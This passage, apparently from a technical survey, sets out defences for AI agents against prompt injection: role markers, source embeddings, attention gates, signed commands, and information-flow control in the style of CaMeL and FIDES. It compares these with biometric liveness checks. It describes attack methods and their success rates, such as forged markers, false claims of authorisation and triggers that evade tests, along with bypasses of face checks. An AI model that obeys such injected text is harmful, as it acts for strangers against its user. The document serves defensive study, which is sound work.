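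Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both mark untrusted text by putting it in an input message with the same format, so the drop from 78.8% to 8.8% comes entirely from how the model learned to treat that text. This shows that an unforgeable label can be nearly useless to a model that has not learned to rely on it.

Training can also teach a model the wrong rule. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign maths problems, each preceded by one worked example. It got 2% right, compared with 93.7% for the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign often failed because it answered the example instead. Its training data contained only single exchanges with one real instruction, and it seems to have learned to treat later instructions as data. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training might fix this.

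### Adding the source to every token

Role markers identify the source of text only at the edges of a message, and a model can mistake a forged marker for a real one. Source embeddings instead label every token with its source.

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Normally the word "forward" gets the same vector x whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model that shares vectors this way and does not enforce a separation between control and data cannot prevent every injection. A source embedding adds a vector e(s) to x, where s is the source recorded by the harness and e(s) is learned for that source. The attacker can choose x by choosing the word, but only the harness sets s. The proof does not directly apply to a model that enforces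 a separation, but adding a vector does not guarantee that the model will enforce one.

Adding a vector alone has had disappointing results. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2024 design called Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned vector to each token according to its role, against ordinary fine-tuning with reserved markers and a prompt explaining them. Across six models, the added vector brought little or no average improvement against indirect injection. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe separated data from instructions perfectly just after the vector was added, but in later layers it did only about as well as on the ordinary model.

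Their own design, ASIDE, rotates the vector of each data token by taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The new vector is at right angles to the old one but holds the same information, and the rotation adds no learned parameters. An email client using ASIDE would rotate every token of every message, and a sender could not prevent it.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 51,800 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. On one set of indirect injections, the average success rate fell from 45.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 28.1% with ASIDE, and on another from 14.7% to 4.9%. The reduction varied widely between models. On the first set, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

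They also tested whether the rotation itself was responsible by removing it from only the injected words, which gave those words unrotated vectors like those of instructions. The model then obeyed them almost twice as often. This is good causal evidence that the model used the mark, though it still obeyed some marked commands. The main tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, so they show little about an attacker who adapts or an agent that works over many steps.

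Shilov and colleagues, three of whom had worked on ASIDE, later tried it on an agent. They adapted it to gpt-oss-20b in several ways and picked the best version, which completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. The original model completed 63% of them. In 79 of the 95 tasks, the adapted version never got a result from a tool, and in one its output said it was fetching a to-do list, but it didn't call the tool to do so. When asked to summarise two emails, one of them about marketing videos for a property firm, it produced made-up messages about tax credits and a quote-management system. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against this version, but its difficulty using tools would also make it hard to misuse.

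### Separate streams

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, changed the shape of the input as well. In their models, each role has its own stream of tokens. At each step, the model reads one token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream. Each stream has its own position numbers and a learned vector that the model adds to the stream's tokens, so the mark is again x + e(s). Because each stream holds only one role, it also needs no boundary markers that an attacker could copy.

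Su and colleagues trained two small models on ordinary instructions, once with streams and once with the same data in a single sequence. Streams lowered the success rate of one set of indirect injections from 76% to 42% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% on Qwen3-4B, without any training on attacks. On Gandalf, a set of attempts to extract a password, more than 95% still succeeded. The attacks came from existing collections, and none was tailored to models with streams. The tests used only three streams, for the system prompt, the user's text and the reply, with the attacks in the user's stream. An inbox assistant would need another stream to separate strangers' emails from the owner's requests, which the tests did not include.

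### The Provenance-Aware Transformer

In the designs so far, the model can still read marked text freely and has to decide how much weight to give it. The Provenance-Aware Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, also limits how much the model can read. It assigns every token to one of four "rings", a term from operating systems. Ring 0 holds the operator's system prompt, Ring 1 the model's own output, Ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and Ring 3 untrusted outside material.

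The harness assigns the rings before the model runs, and the model uses them in two places. The first is a source embedding with an adjustable strength:

x = token vector + α × origin vector

The number α starts at 0.1 and changes during training. Without it, the model could obscure the text's origin when it rescales its vectors immediately afterwards.

The second is in attention. To process a token, an attention head scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The higher a token's weight, the more it contributes. Zhang and colleagues add a number to each score, which depends only on the two rings involved:

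score = usual score + B(ring of the reading token, ring of the token read)

B is a table of 16 numbers, the same for every head in every layer. At the start of the second stage of training, 14 are zero and the other two are large negative numbers. Those two apply when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to Ring 3 tokens. Subtracting 5 from a score, for example, would leave a token with less than 1% of its former weight before the weights are rescaled. The restriction covers the user's tokens because a later user message could otherwise pick up the attacker's influence and pass it on. The system prompt doesn't need the restriction because it comes first and tokens can't attend to anything after them.

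### Training origins to mean something

An existing model has not learned to use a new origin vector, so Zhang and colleagues train it in two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples of chat, exam questions, arithmetic and code, all with ring labels. Two extra penalties push the origin vectors for the system prompt and the user to point in different directions, and the system prompt's vector to be longer. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected instruction to output a telltale word. The correct answer is always the one the model should give without the injection.

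They tested the result on four models. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on one test set built like the training data and two that differ from it.

| Version of the model | Familiar set | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same second-stage training, no origin components | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Full design | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Full design with B set to zero | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

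Training alone provided nearly all of the protection against familiar attacks, while the new components helped against unfamiliar ones. DataSentinel has only 178 examples, but the new components also helped on a larger set of 8,256, where attacks against Mistral-7B succeeded 17.8% of the time with training alone and 0.03% with the full design.

In the last row, B is set to zero but every token keeps its origin vector. The model then obeyed attackers far more often than it had with no defence at all. Attackers still could not forge the vectors, but the model did not use them to resist commands. B had hidden the injections from it throughout the second stage, so it had little need to learn anything from the vectors. Origin vectors might work better in a model trained without B, which would have to learn to rely on them.

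Skipping the first stage barely changed the attack rates but made the model much less useful. On 805 general requests, a judge preferred Llama's answers over the original model's 28.7% of the time without the first stage and 48.8% with it. The first stage was supposed to teach the model what origins mean, but it seems to matter mainly for preserving the model's general abilities.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B with full access to its weights. These succeeded 3.2% and 19.7% of the time against the model with training alone, and 1.4% and 1.6% of the time against the full design. Each attack searched for one text that would work on many inputs, which is harder than tailoring an attack to a single email. The researchers report no separate results for forged role markers.

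The labels raise a bigger doubt. In the second stage of training, only the injected words are in Ring 3, and the harmless data around them is in Ring 2. A real harness can record that message 7 came from a stranger, but not which sentence in it is an attack. It would have to put the whole email in Ring 3, where, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the model suppresses legitimate content just as strongly. The attack rates don't measure this loss, because a model that ignored the entire email would score perfectly. The 805 general requests don't measure it either, because they don't test whether the model can summarise an untrusted document.

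### A separate gate for each attention head

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of turning down attention to all untrusted text at once. Without retraining gpt-oss-20b, they reduced the attention weight of every tool result by the same factor in every head. At about a tenth of the usual weight, 1.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 50.8% of its tasks while under attack. At about one twenty-eighth, less than 0.4% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 22.6% of its tasks. The Provenance-Aware Transformer might avoid some of this drop in task completion, because its training lets the model adjust to the restriction, but it applies the same uniform rule.

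Attention heads do different jobs, so one that helps the model follow instructions could ignore an email while another extracts facts from it. Shilov and colleagues therefore propose Heads of Security, a design that learns separate gates for each head. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention from one kind of source to another. They trained 18,432 gates on SecAlign's preference data and left the rest of gpt-oss-20b unchanged. With these gates, 1.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59.6% of its tasks.

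Shilov and colleagues also tested the gates against a stronger adaptive attack than most of these designs have faced. They trained language models by trial and error to rewrite injections until they worked, with a separate attacker for each defence, and then tried every attacker on every target. Before this training, none of the injections worked, even on the undefended model. Afterwards, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% with SecAlign's training and 10% with the gates. A different attack, with full access to the weights, succeeded in half of the gated model's test cases, but needed about three times as much computation as it did against the other two models.

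Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest why the gates help. In the gated model, the probes identified tool results more clearly as tool results, and injected commands looked less like user text. The gates set the attention weights directly, so the model cannot ignore them as it can ignore a marker, but an attacker can still exploit whatever attention remains.

The gates that stop the model from obeying injected instructions also seem to make it less likely to warn the user about them. When summarising emails, gpt-oss-20b flagged injections in 11% of cases without gates and only 3.1% with them. A minority of gates increase attention to untrusted text, and with only those switched on, the rate rose to 28.2%.

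Another drawback appeared on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent is supposed to adjust its next steps to what it reads. With no attack present, Llama-3.3-70B completed 33.7% of these tasks without gates and 18.3% with them. Shilov and colleagues point out that some work, such as installing software, requires an agent to follow instructions from outside. Gates trained to block every command in untrusted text may also block an installation guide that the user asked the agent to follow.

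## Challenges, signatures and proof that a command is fresh

A source label can be correct without showing when somebody gave a command. If last month's order to forward the invoice reaches the harness again today, labelled "user", the owner may have repeated it or somebody may have sent an old copy. Face recognition has the same problem with replayed videos. One remedy is to ask for something that nobody could have recorded in advance.

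### Random movements and coloured light

An active liveness check picks an action at random, such as turning the head to the left, asks the user to perform it and looks for it in the video. Because the action is random, an old recording is unlikely to show it. If the system asks for three movements in a row, each picked from a list of four, there are 64 possible sequences, so a recording of one will match about once in 64 attempts.

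Random requests give little protection without a time limit. An attacker could prepare four short clips, one for each movement, and play them in whatever order the system asks for. With a time limit, the attacker has to recognise each request, find the right clip and play it in time.

The time limit is hard to set because people respond slowly to a request to move, some much more slowly than others. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Face Flashing*, point out that a computer can synthesise a response faster than a person can give one, so a limit long enough for slow users is also long enough for attackers. They therefore replaced the movement with light. The screen flashes random colours at the user, and the camera records what the face reflects. Reflection takes practically no time, whereas an attacker has to read the colour, compute a face lit in that colour and display it. Ten flashes,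 each in one of eight colours, would allow over a billion sequences, so preparing clips in advance would not be practical either.

Tang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to do all this in the time the camera takes to scan one row of a picture. Their software also checks that the light falls on something with the shape of a face and not on a flat surface. It was right 98.8% of the time overall and 97.3% in the worst conditions they tried.

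The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the camera or the device that runs the check. An attacker who controls the device could learn how it generates the colours and prepare the right responses. Tang and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for cash machines and door locks, but not for a phone without special protective hardware.

### Live face swaps

Synthetic video soon weakened checks that ask for movements. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) reports that false videos made from a single photo of the victim easily passed three companies' checks. Asking for movements was only marginally more secure than asking for nothing, and neither the choice of movements nor the length of the sequence made a difference.

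Face-swap programs can now replace an attacker's face with the victim's in every frame of a live webcam video. When the system asks for a turn to the left, the attacker turns left and the false face turns too. The response is fresh even though it comes from the attacker, who doesn't have to foresee the request, so choosing requests at random no longer helps in the way it did against recordings.

A request can still help by making the swap harder to compute. Face-swap programs tend to make visible mistakes when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of the face, and an ordinary detector can look for those mistakes. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured how much such requests improve detection. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with another person's face, generated by DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion. The detector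 had not been trained on output from either program. The table shows its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the user does | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changes expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turns or leans the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covers part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combines two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be chance. The clearest is a drop when people covered part of the face against FaceFusion. This may be because the researchers ran FaceFusion with an optional component that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face, but they did not test it without the component. Earlier research had found covering the face effective against older programs.

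Averaging over all the movements in a session worked much better than relying on any one of them, with an AUROC of 0.988 compared with 0.878 for holding still. The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These figures exclude sessions that ran out of time, and the researchers did not record how many there were.

Responses were also slower in face-swapped sessions, with a median of 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive, compared with 3.1 in genuine sessions. Timing best distinguished genuine from swapped sessions when people were asked to cover part of the face. For FaceFusion, this request gave some of the strongest timing evidence, although it gave the weakest visual evidence. Part of the delay came from the face-swap program and the virtual camera, and a faster computer might remove that part. Firc and colleagues recommend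 retesting requests whenever attack tools change.

### Attesting the camera

All the attacks in that study entered behind the camera. Seven years earlier, *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019) had shown a hardware version. The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, built a module that passed a computer's video output to a phone's processor as if it came from the phone's own camera. Because the camera doesn't film a screen or a printed photo, the video keeps its colour and focus, and a detector has no pixels or paper grain to find. They recommended checking the camera hardware itself, and warned that many apps recognised a phone by identifiers that an attacker could fake with a little effort.

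Device attestation is a stronger check. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip. The company checking someone's identity sends the device a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a description of the software the device is running. An old response fails because it contains an old number. Active liveness also sends a random request, but the response comes from a face instead of a chip. Attestation can't show that a person is in front of the camera, since a genuine phone will film a printed photo, so the system still needs a check for presentation attacks.

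NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require companies that check identity remotely to look for signs of virtual cameras, simulated phones and phones with their protections removed. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, authenticating the camera or using device attestation. If a member of staff is on the call, the company must also make random requests, such as asking the person being checked to move an object between the camera and their face. NIST says liveness checks make camera-bypass attacks harder but are not enough to stop them all. According to Biometric Update, experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation inside the camera technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon. Many consumer cameras lack it.

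In October 2024 the European standards committee, CEN, approved a standard for testing these defences, CEN/TS 18099, for provisional use, initially for three years. France's standards body proposed an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, and ISO members voted on it at the end of 2024. The first working draft followed in April 2025, and in 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the document as a working draft, with the comment period closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article about a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned year of publication.

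The same article explains that European testers grade an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise and other resources it requires. Attacks using virtual cameras and simulated phones are graded "substantial", and replacing the video deep inside a phone's operating system is graded "high". An attack's points can fall as tools make it easier, so a grade that a system earned against hard attacks may later show only that it resists easier ones.

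Some people in the industry want to stop treating video as evidence. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of Verifyo proposes relying on signed identity data, so that "the verifier checks a signature, not a face on a screen". Replacing face checks with signatures is difficult because someone eventually has to connect the signature to a person. Signatures are easier to use for an owner's typed commands, which are already data on a device that can sign them.

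### A test task with a known answer

Known-answer detection is the closest text counterpart of a random request. It gives a model a small secret task next to a piece of text to test whether that text can hijack the model.

1. The harness makes up a random code, say 7F3K, that the stranger cannot guess.
2. It gives a model the instruction to repeat the code and ignore everything after it, followed by the text of message 7.
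3. If the model's reply is the code, the harness treats the message as safe and passes it to the assistant.
4. If the reply is anything else, the harness treats the message as an attack, because something in it has diverted the model from its task.

The method needs no list of known attacks, and in principle it works well against an email that tells the model to drop what it is doing. Its weakness is that the code is secret from the attacker but not from the model. Because the attacker's text is in the same input as the code, the attacker can tell the model to complete any earlier task and *then* do what the attacker wants. The attacker can also tell the model to follow the command only when the input looks like an assistant at work and not like a test. Neither attack requires the attacker to learn the code, just as a person using a live face-swap program doesn't need to guess the next movement.

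Accepting only the code, with nothing after it, would catch a model that returns the code and also follows the injected instruction during the test, but not one that follows the instruction only during the real job. Running the test and the job together would remove the difference between them. But a correct code would then show only that the model still did the test task, and the model might also have forwarded the invoice.

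Edelman and colleagues' related check asked models whether the user had sent a certain passage, and it mostly failed once the attacker's text told the model how to answer. Known-answer detection asks for a code instead of a judgement, but it also depends on a model that the attacker may already be steering. It can screen out careless attacks, but success against fixed attacks is little evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about the test.

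### Signing a command

A signature moves the check out of the model. Suppose the owner's phone and the harness share a secret key, k, that nobody else has. When the owner types a command, m, the phone picks a number, n, that it has never used before, and computes

t = MAC(k, m, n)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a standard calculation that turns a key and some data into a short string, the tag t. Anyone with the key can compute the tag. Without the key, finding the right tag for new data is not practical, even for someone who has seen many correct ones. The phone sends m, n and t, and the harness does the following:

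1. It computes MAC(k, m, n) from the command and number it received, and rejects the message if the result differs from t.
2. It rejects the message if n is on its list of used numbers.
3. Otherwise, it adds n to the list and passes m to the model with the user's role.

In this example, the command is "Forward the latest invoice to the accountant" and the number is 4817. The table shows what happens in four attacks.

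| Attack | What reaches the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged command | A new command with an invented tag | Stopped, because the tag is wrong |
| Altered command | The owner's message with a different recipient | Stopped, because the tag no longer fits |
| Replayed command | An exact copy of the owner's message | Stopped, because 4817 is already on the list |
| Malicious email that the owner pastes in | A new message with a correct tag and a new number | Not stopped |

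The one-time number is essential for the third case because the copy has the same words and tag as a command the owner did sign.

Small details can undo the protection. If the phone wrote the number directly after the command before computing the tag, "pay 10" with the number 5 and "pay 1" with the number 05 would both become "pay 105" and get the same tag, so an attacker could turn one into the other. Giving every number the same length prevents this. The tag should also cover the receiving agent's name, or an attacker could copy the message to a second agent that has the same key but its own list of numbers.

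Refusing to accept a number twice stops a command from being reused, but doesn't prove that it is recent. Someone who intercepts the owner's message might deliver it a month later, and the harness would accept it because 4817 would not be on the list. To prove that a command is fresh, the harness can choose the number itself, send it to the phone when the owner presses "send", and accept it for only a minute. Like an active liveness check, this uses a random request and a time limit. It is much more secure than the face version because a face-swap program can turn a false head but can't compute a tag without the key.

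In the last row of the table, the owner has copied a stranger's email into the chat and sent it. The phone signs the whole message, and the signature correctly shows that the message came from the owner's phone. A more careful app could track which words the owner typed and which came from the clipboard, sign the two parts separately and give the pasted part less authority. That would help an owner who pastes in an email for a summary, but no signature can help if the email persuades the owner to type the command.

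### Prompt Fencing

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) extends signing from the user's commands to every part of the input. Software wraps each part in tags stating whether it contains instructions or content and whether to trust it, then signs the part together with this description. Unlike a MAC, the digital signatures Peh uses have separate keys for signing and checking, so the software that checks a signature cannot make one. A gateway checks every signature before the model runs and rejects the entire input if any fails.

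Peh tested the scheme on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having them rate restaurants from written reviews. Half the reviews contained an attack, which consisted of a false end of the review followed by an instruction to give a particular rating. Fencing cut the number of successful attacks from 260 in 300 to none in 300. Making and checking the signatures took about two milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the model's roughly five seconds.

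The fall from 260 to zero is almost no evidence that signatures work, however, because none of the 300 attacks tried to forge a tag, so the gateway had no bad signature to find. The fenced inputs also began with rules telling the model never to obey commands in untrusted parts, while the unfenced inputs had neither tags nor rules. Unsigned tags with the same rules might have done just as well. The attacks were all of one kind, and nobody adapted them to the defence. Zhang and colleagues' test of random-string markers gives reason to expect worse results elsewhere, because Llama-3-8B often obeyed commands inside the marked text.

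Peh tested forgery separately, with a single input that closed the untrusted part early and opened a false trusted one. The gateway rejected it, as expected from the mathematics of signatures. But because the gateway rejects the whole input, a stranger who puts a false tag in an email might stop the assistant from summarising any of the morning's messages. Peh treats attacks that only disable the system as out of scope, but a harness could prevent this attack by rewriting such tags as harmless characters when the email arrives.

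Prompt Fencing doesn't fully prevent replay either. Each part can have a timestamp, but the published checking procedure doesn't compare it with the current time or keep a list of signatures it has already accepted. If faulty or hostile software put last month's signed instruction back into the input, the gateway would let it through.

### Authenticated prompts

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that protects against replay. The system counts the steps in each session and includes the current count in every signed tool call. The software that controls the tools refuses a call with an old count, an old timestamp or another session's identifier.

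They also sign the instructions that an agent produces for itself. The owner's request for a summary might lead to the instruction "open message 7". The software signs this together with the signature of the instruction it came from and the owner's original request, so anyone can trace it back to the owner.

A further mechanism protects the record of the session. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if the data changes at all. After each step, the system computes

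new hash = SHA-256(old hash, signature on the call, result)

where SHA-256 is a standard way of computing hashes. Each hash depends on all the earlier steps, so someone who later inserts a line saying that the user is an administrator will break the chain. The chain would not reveal false details that an assistant saved in the normal course of its work, as Gemini did in Rehberger's demonstration, because it would record them accurately.

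Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, including replays, injected commands, disguised commands and false entries in the agent's history, with no false alarms. They assume the attacker can control outside documents, influence the conversation and know the agent's tools and rules, but can't break the cryptography, tamper with the register of agents or compromise the model's provider. They list one representative attack per category and don't give the number of trials, so the 100% detection rate could rest on very few attempts. They also call the categories exhaustive, but six examples can't establish that.

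The design also has a limit that more trials would not remove. The software signs the agent's instructions with the agent's own key. If message 7 fools the model into forwarding the invoice, the software will sign "forward the invoice" as a step in the owner's request for a summary, and the signature will be valid. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their signatures do not verify intent. To stop the forwarding, their system relies on rules that each new instruction inherits from the owner's request and can only tighten. An optional language model also scores how far each step has drifted from that request, but the researchers treat the score as advice, not a security boundary.

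### The model still reads unsigned text

Perfect verification of the owner's request would not have stopped the original attack on the inbox. The assistant has to read the stranger's email to summarise it, so the harness can't reject everything the owner has not signed. Once the email is in the input, signatures give no further protection because the model doesn't check them. Whether the model obeys the email then depends on its training and on any marks of origin in the input.

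Signing the email as well doesn't change this, as an example in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) shows. Neelou and colleagues propose attaching a hash to each piece of input so that software can check its integrity. In their example, an assistant fetches 1,337 emails, one of which contains an injected command, and the harness attaches a single hash to the whole batch. The hash can show that nobody changed the emails after they arrived, but the command was already in them. The assistant notices the command because its input includes rules to distrust outside text. Neelou and colleagues report no experiments, and concede that models may differ in how well they follow such rules.

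Signatures are still useful to an agent that receives commands through many channels. They keep an email sent in the owner's name from being mistaken for a message from the owner's phone, and they let a second agent check that an order relayed by the first originally came from a person. This protects the harness's record of who gave each command. Edelman and colleagues' mismatch alarm needs a true record to compare with the model's own reading, so signing would strengthen the alarm.

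### Asking the user before acting

Signing can also cover the agent's next action. Before the assistant forwards the invoice, the harness could send the owner's phone the exact action, including the recipient's address, with a new one-time number. The harness would forward the invoice only if the phone returned a correct tag for that action and number. The model couldn't produce the tag even if the stranger's email had misled it, because it doesn't have the key.

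A plain confirmation button is a weaker form of the same idea. Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension forge the click. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the user's own "yes" set off an action the user knew nothing about. Tying each approval to one stated action would have prevented the Gemini attack. Ordinary software has to produce that statement by copying the recipient and the amount from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the stranger as the accountant.

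None of this helps if the owner doesn't read the question. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a year of 250 working days. If one of those requests is an attack, an owner who approves everything without looking will be right 99.99% of the time. Reading each request carefully takes time and almost never turns anything up, so people have good reason to start approving out of habit. An attacker then needs only a request that looks ordinary at a glance.

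Apple's Face ID normally unlocks a phone only if the owner's eyes are open and looking at it, so that nobody can unlock it by pointing it at a sleeping owner. Chen, Ma and Ma found in 2019 that the check was less thorough when the owner wore glasses. They put black and white tape on an ordinary pair to imitate open eyes, placed the glasses on a sleeping volunteer, unlocked the phone and transferred money from it. The check had accepted a sign of attention from someone who was asleep, and a user can similarly click "approve" without paying attention.

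One answer is to ask for approval less often, so that a request is unusual enough to be worth reading. Neelou and colleagues suggest confirmation for sensitive details such as bank account numbers, and human review of emails that leave the company. They note that employees can't be relied on to check the details of every invoice. Asking less often requires rules about which actions are safe without approval, and an attacker will look for harmful actions that those rules allow.

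The harness could also make the owner think before approving. Instead of showing a button, it could ask the owner to type the last four digits of the account that will receive the money, or to pick the recipient from a list of similar names. This works like a random request in active liveness, and likewise takes extra time. Few owners would accept the delay for every email, but many might for a large payment. The check would protect them from an agent that had misread an email, but not from a fraud they believed themselves. A financial controller who thought the chief executive had asked for $88,000 would type the digits correctly.

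## Deciding what each source may cause the agent to do

If ordinary software controls which actions can go ahead without approval, the defence no longer depends on the model recognising every false instruction. The stranger's email may fool the assistant into trying to forward the invoice, but the harness can still block the attempt.

Face recognition systems can also limit what a match permits. A lock can require a badge as well as a face match, and a bank can accept a match for showing a balance but not for moving money. An attacker whose mask fools the matcher can then do only what a match alone allows.

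*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) compared telling a model a rule with enforcing it. Injected text on web pages led browser agents to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise such access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the service that granted the access enforced the same rule, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent was still fooled into sending the request every time. The service still granted every request that the user's task named.

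Recognition is especially weak against emails that claim permission. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other made an ordinary request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, were close to chance at telling them apart, and one scored slightly below chance. The researchers then had a language model rewrite emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message that its user had not authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common trick was to quote an earlier message that the user had never written. This trick doesn't work against a rule based on origin, because a quotation inside a stranger's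 email still came from the stranger.

### The integrity rule

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a harmful action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a computer security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads low-trust data drops to the trust level of that data and may not change anything at a higher level. For agents, this becomes the integrity rule that a decision influenced by low-trust data may not trigger a high-trust action without endorsement. Endorsement means that someone with authority explicitly lets named untrusted content direct the agent.

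Software can enforce the rule by labelling every piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted, and passing the labels on:

label of a result = U if any input is U, otherwise T

Nobody can say exactly which words in a language model's context influenced its output, so all of them count as inputs. One untrusted email therefore makes everything the model produces afterwards untrusted.

A second set of labels protects secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each piece of data carries a list of people who may read it. A text made from two pieces may go only to people on both lists. If the owner and the accountant may read an invoice, and the owner and a lawyer may read a contract, only the owner may read a document that combines the two.

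The software that applies these rules has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Security engineers have called this kind of software a reference monitor since the 1970s. It should not accept the model's explanation for an action as permission, because an injection can shape the explanation too. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) have the server check the agent's stated reason for a call against the server's records. A mismatch can block the call, but even a convincing reason cannot permit a call that the rules forbid.

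### The inbox, step by step

The table applies the rule to the stranger's command in message 7.

| Item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | T | It came from the owner through the chat |
| The text of message 7 | U | It came from an outside sender |
| The address in message 7 | U | It is part of an untrusted text |
| The model's decision to forward the invoice | U | The model had message 7 in its context |
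| The resulting send call | U, but sending requires T | The harness blocks it |

The summary is also untrusted, but the rule does not restrict showing it to the owner. If the owner did want the invoice to go to that address, the harness could show the exact call and let the owner endorse it. The secrecy labels separately block the call, because the stranger is not one of the invoice's permitted readers. That check would work even if somebody had wrongly labelled the email as trusted.

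Now suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the inbox *and* send the summary to the accountant. The rule blocks this call too, because the model making it has read untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues found that a basic agent using GPT-4o completed 75% of AgentDojo's office tasks without such checks and 37% with them. To avoid this loss, a system has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

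### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Willison proposed a way to do this in April 2023, which he called the dual LLM pattern. One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works:

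1. The planning model sees the owner's request, but no emails, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter gives the email to the second model and stores the answer in a variable. The planning model doesn't see the answer.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
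5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policy and allows or denies the call.

For the summary that goes to the accountant, the program might be:

```
emails = read_inbox(today)
summary = reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to=accountant, body=summary)
```

The stranger's command can't add a fourth line, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It can still corrupt the summary that the third line sends.

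An attacker can also exploit a fixed program if one of its values comes from untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the invoice to the address in the accountant's latest email. A stranger who writes under the accountant's name could supply that address without changing any step of the program. Because the tags show that the address came from an email, the policy can require the owner's approval before the assistant sends anything there.

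Tags can get lost when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that if each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, one agent can write a value from a tool result into its instructions to another, which would then treat the value as part of a trusted request. The paper's version uses separate channels for instructions and data, and the data keeps its tags when it passes between agents.

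According to Narisetty and colleagues, with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks depends heavily on the planning model. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that with GPT-4o, CaMeL completed only 53% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 79% without a defence.

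### FIDES spreads labels with the data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also implements the dual LLM pattern. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, so it doesn't have to write the whole plan in advance. The software hides any part of a tool result that would lower the trust level of the model's context. For example, the model might see a variable name such as #read_emails_0.body in place of the body of message 7. It can pass that variable to a tool, or have the second model summarise it, without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks sensitive tools.

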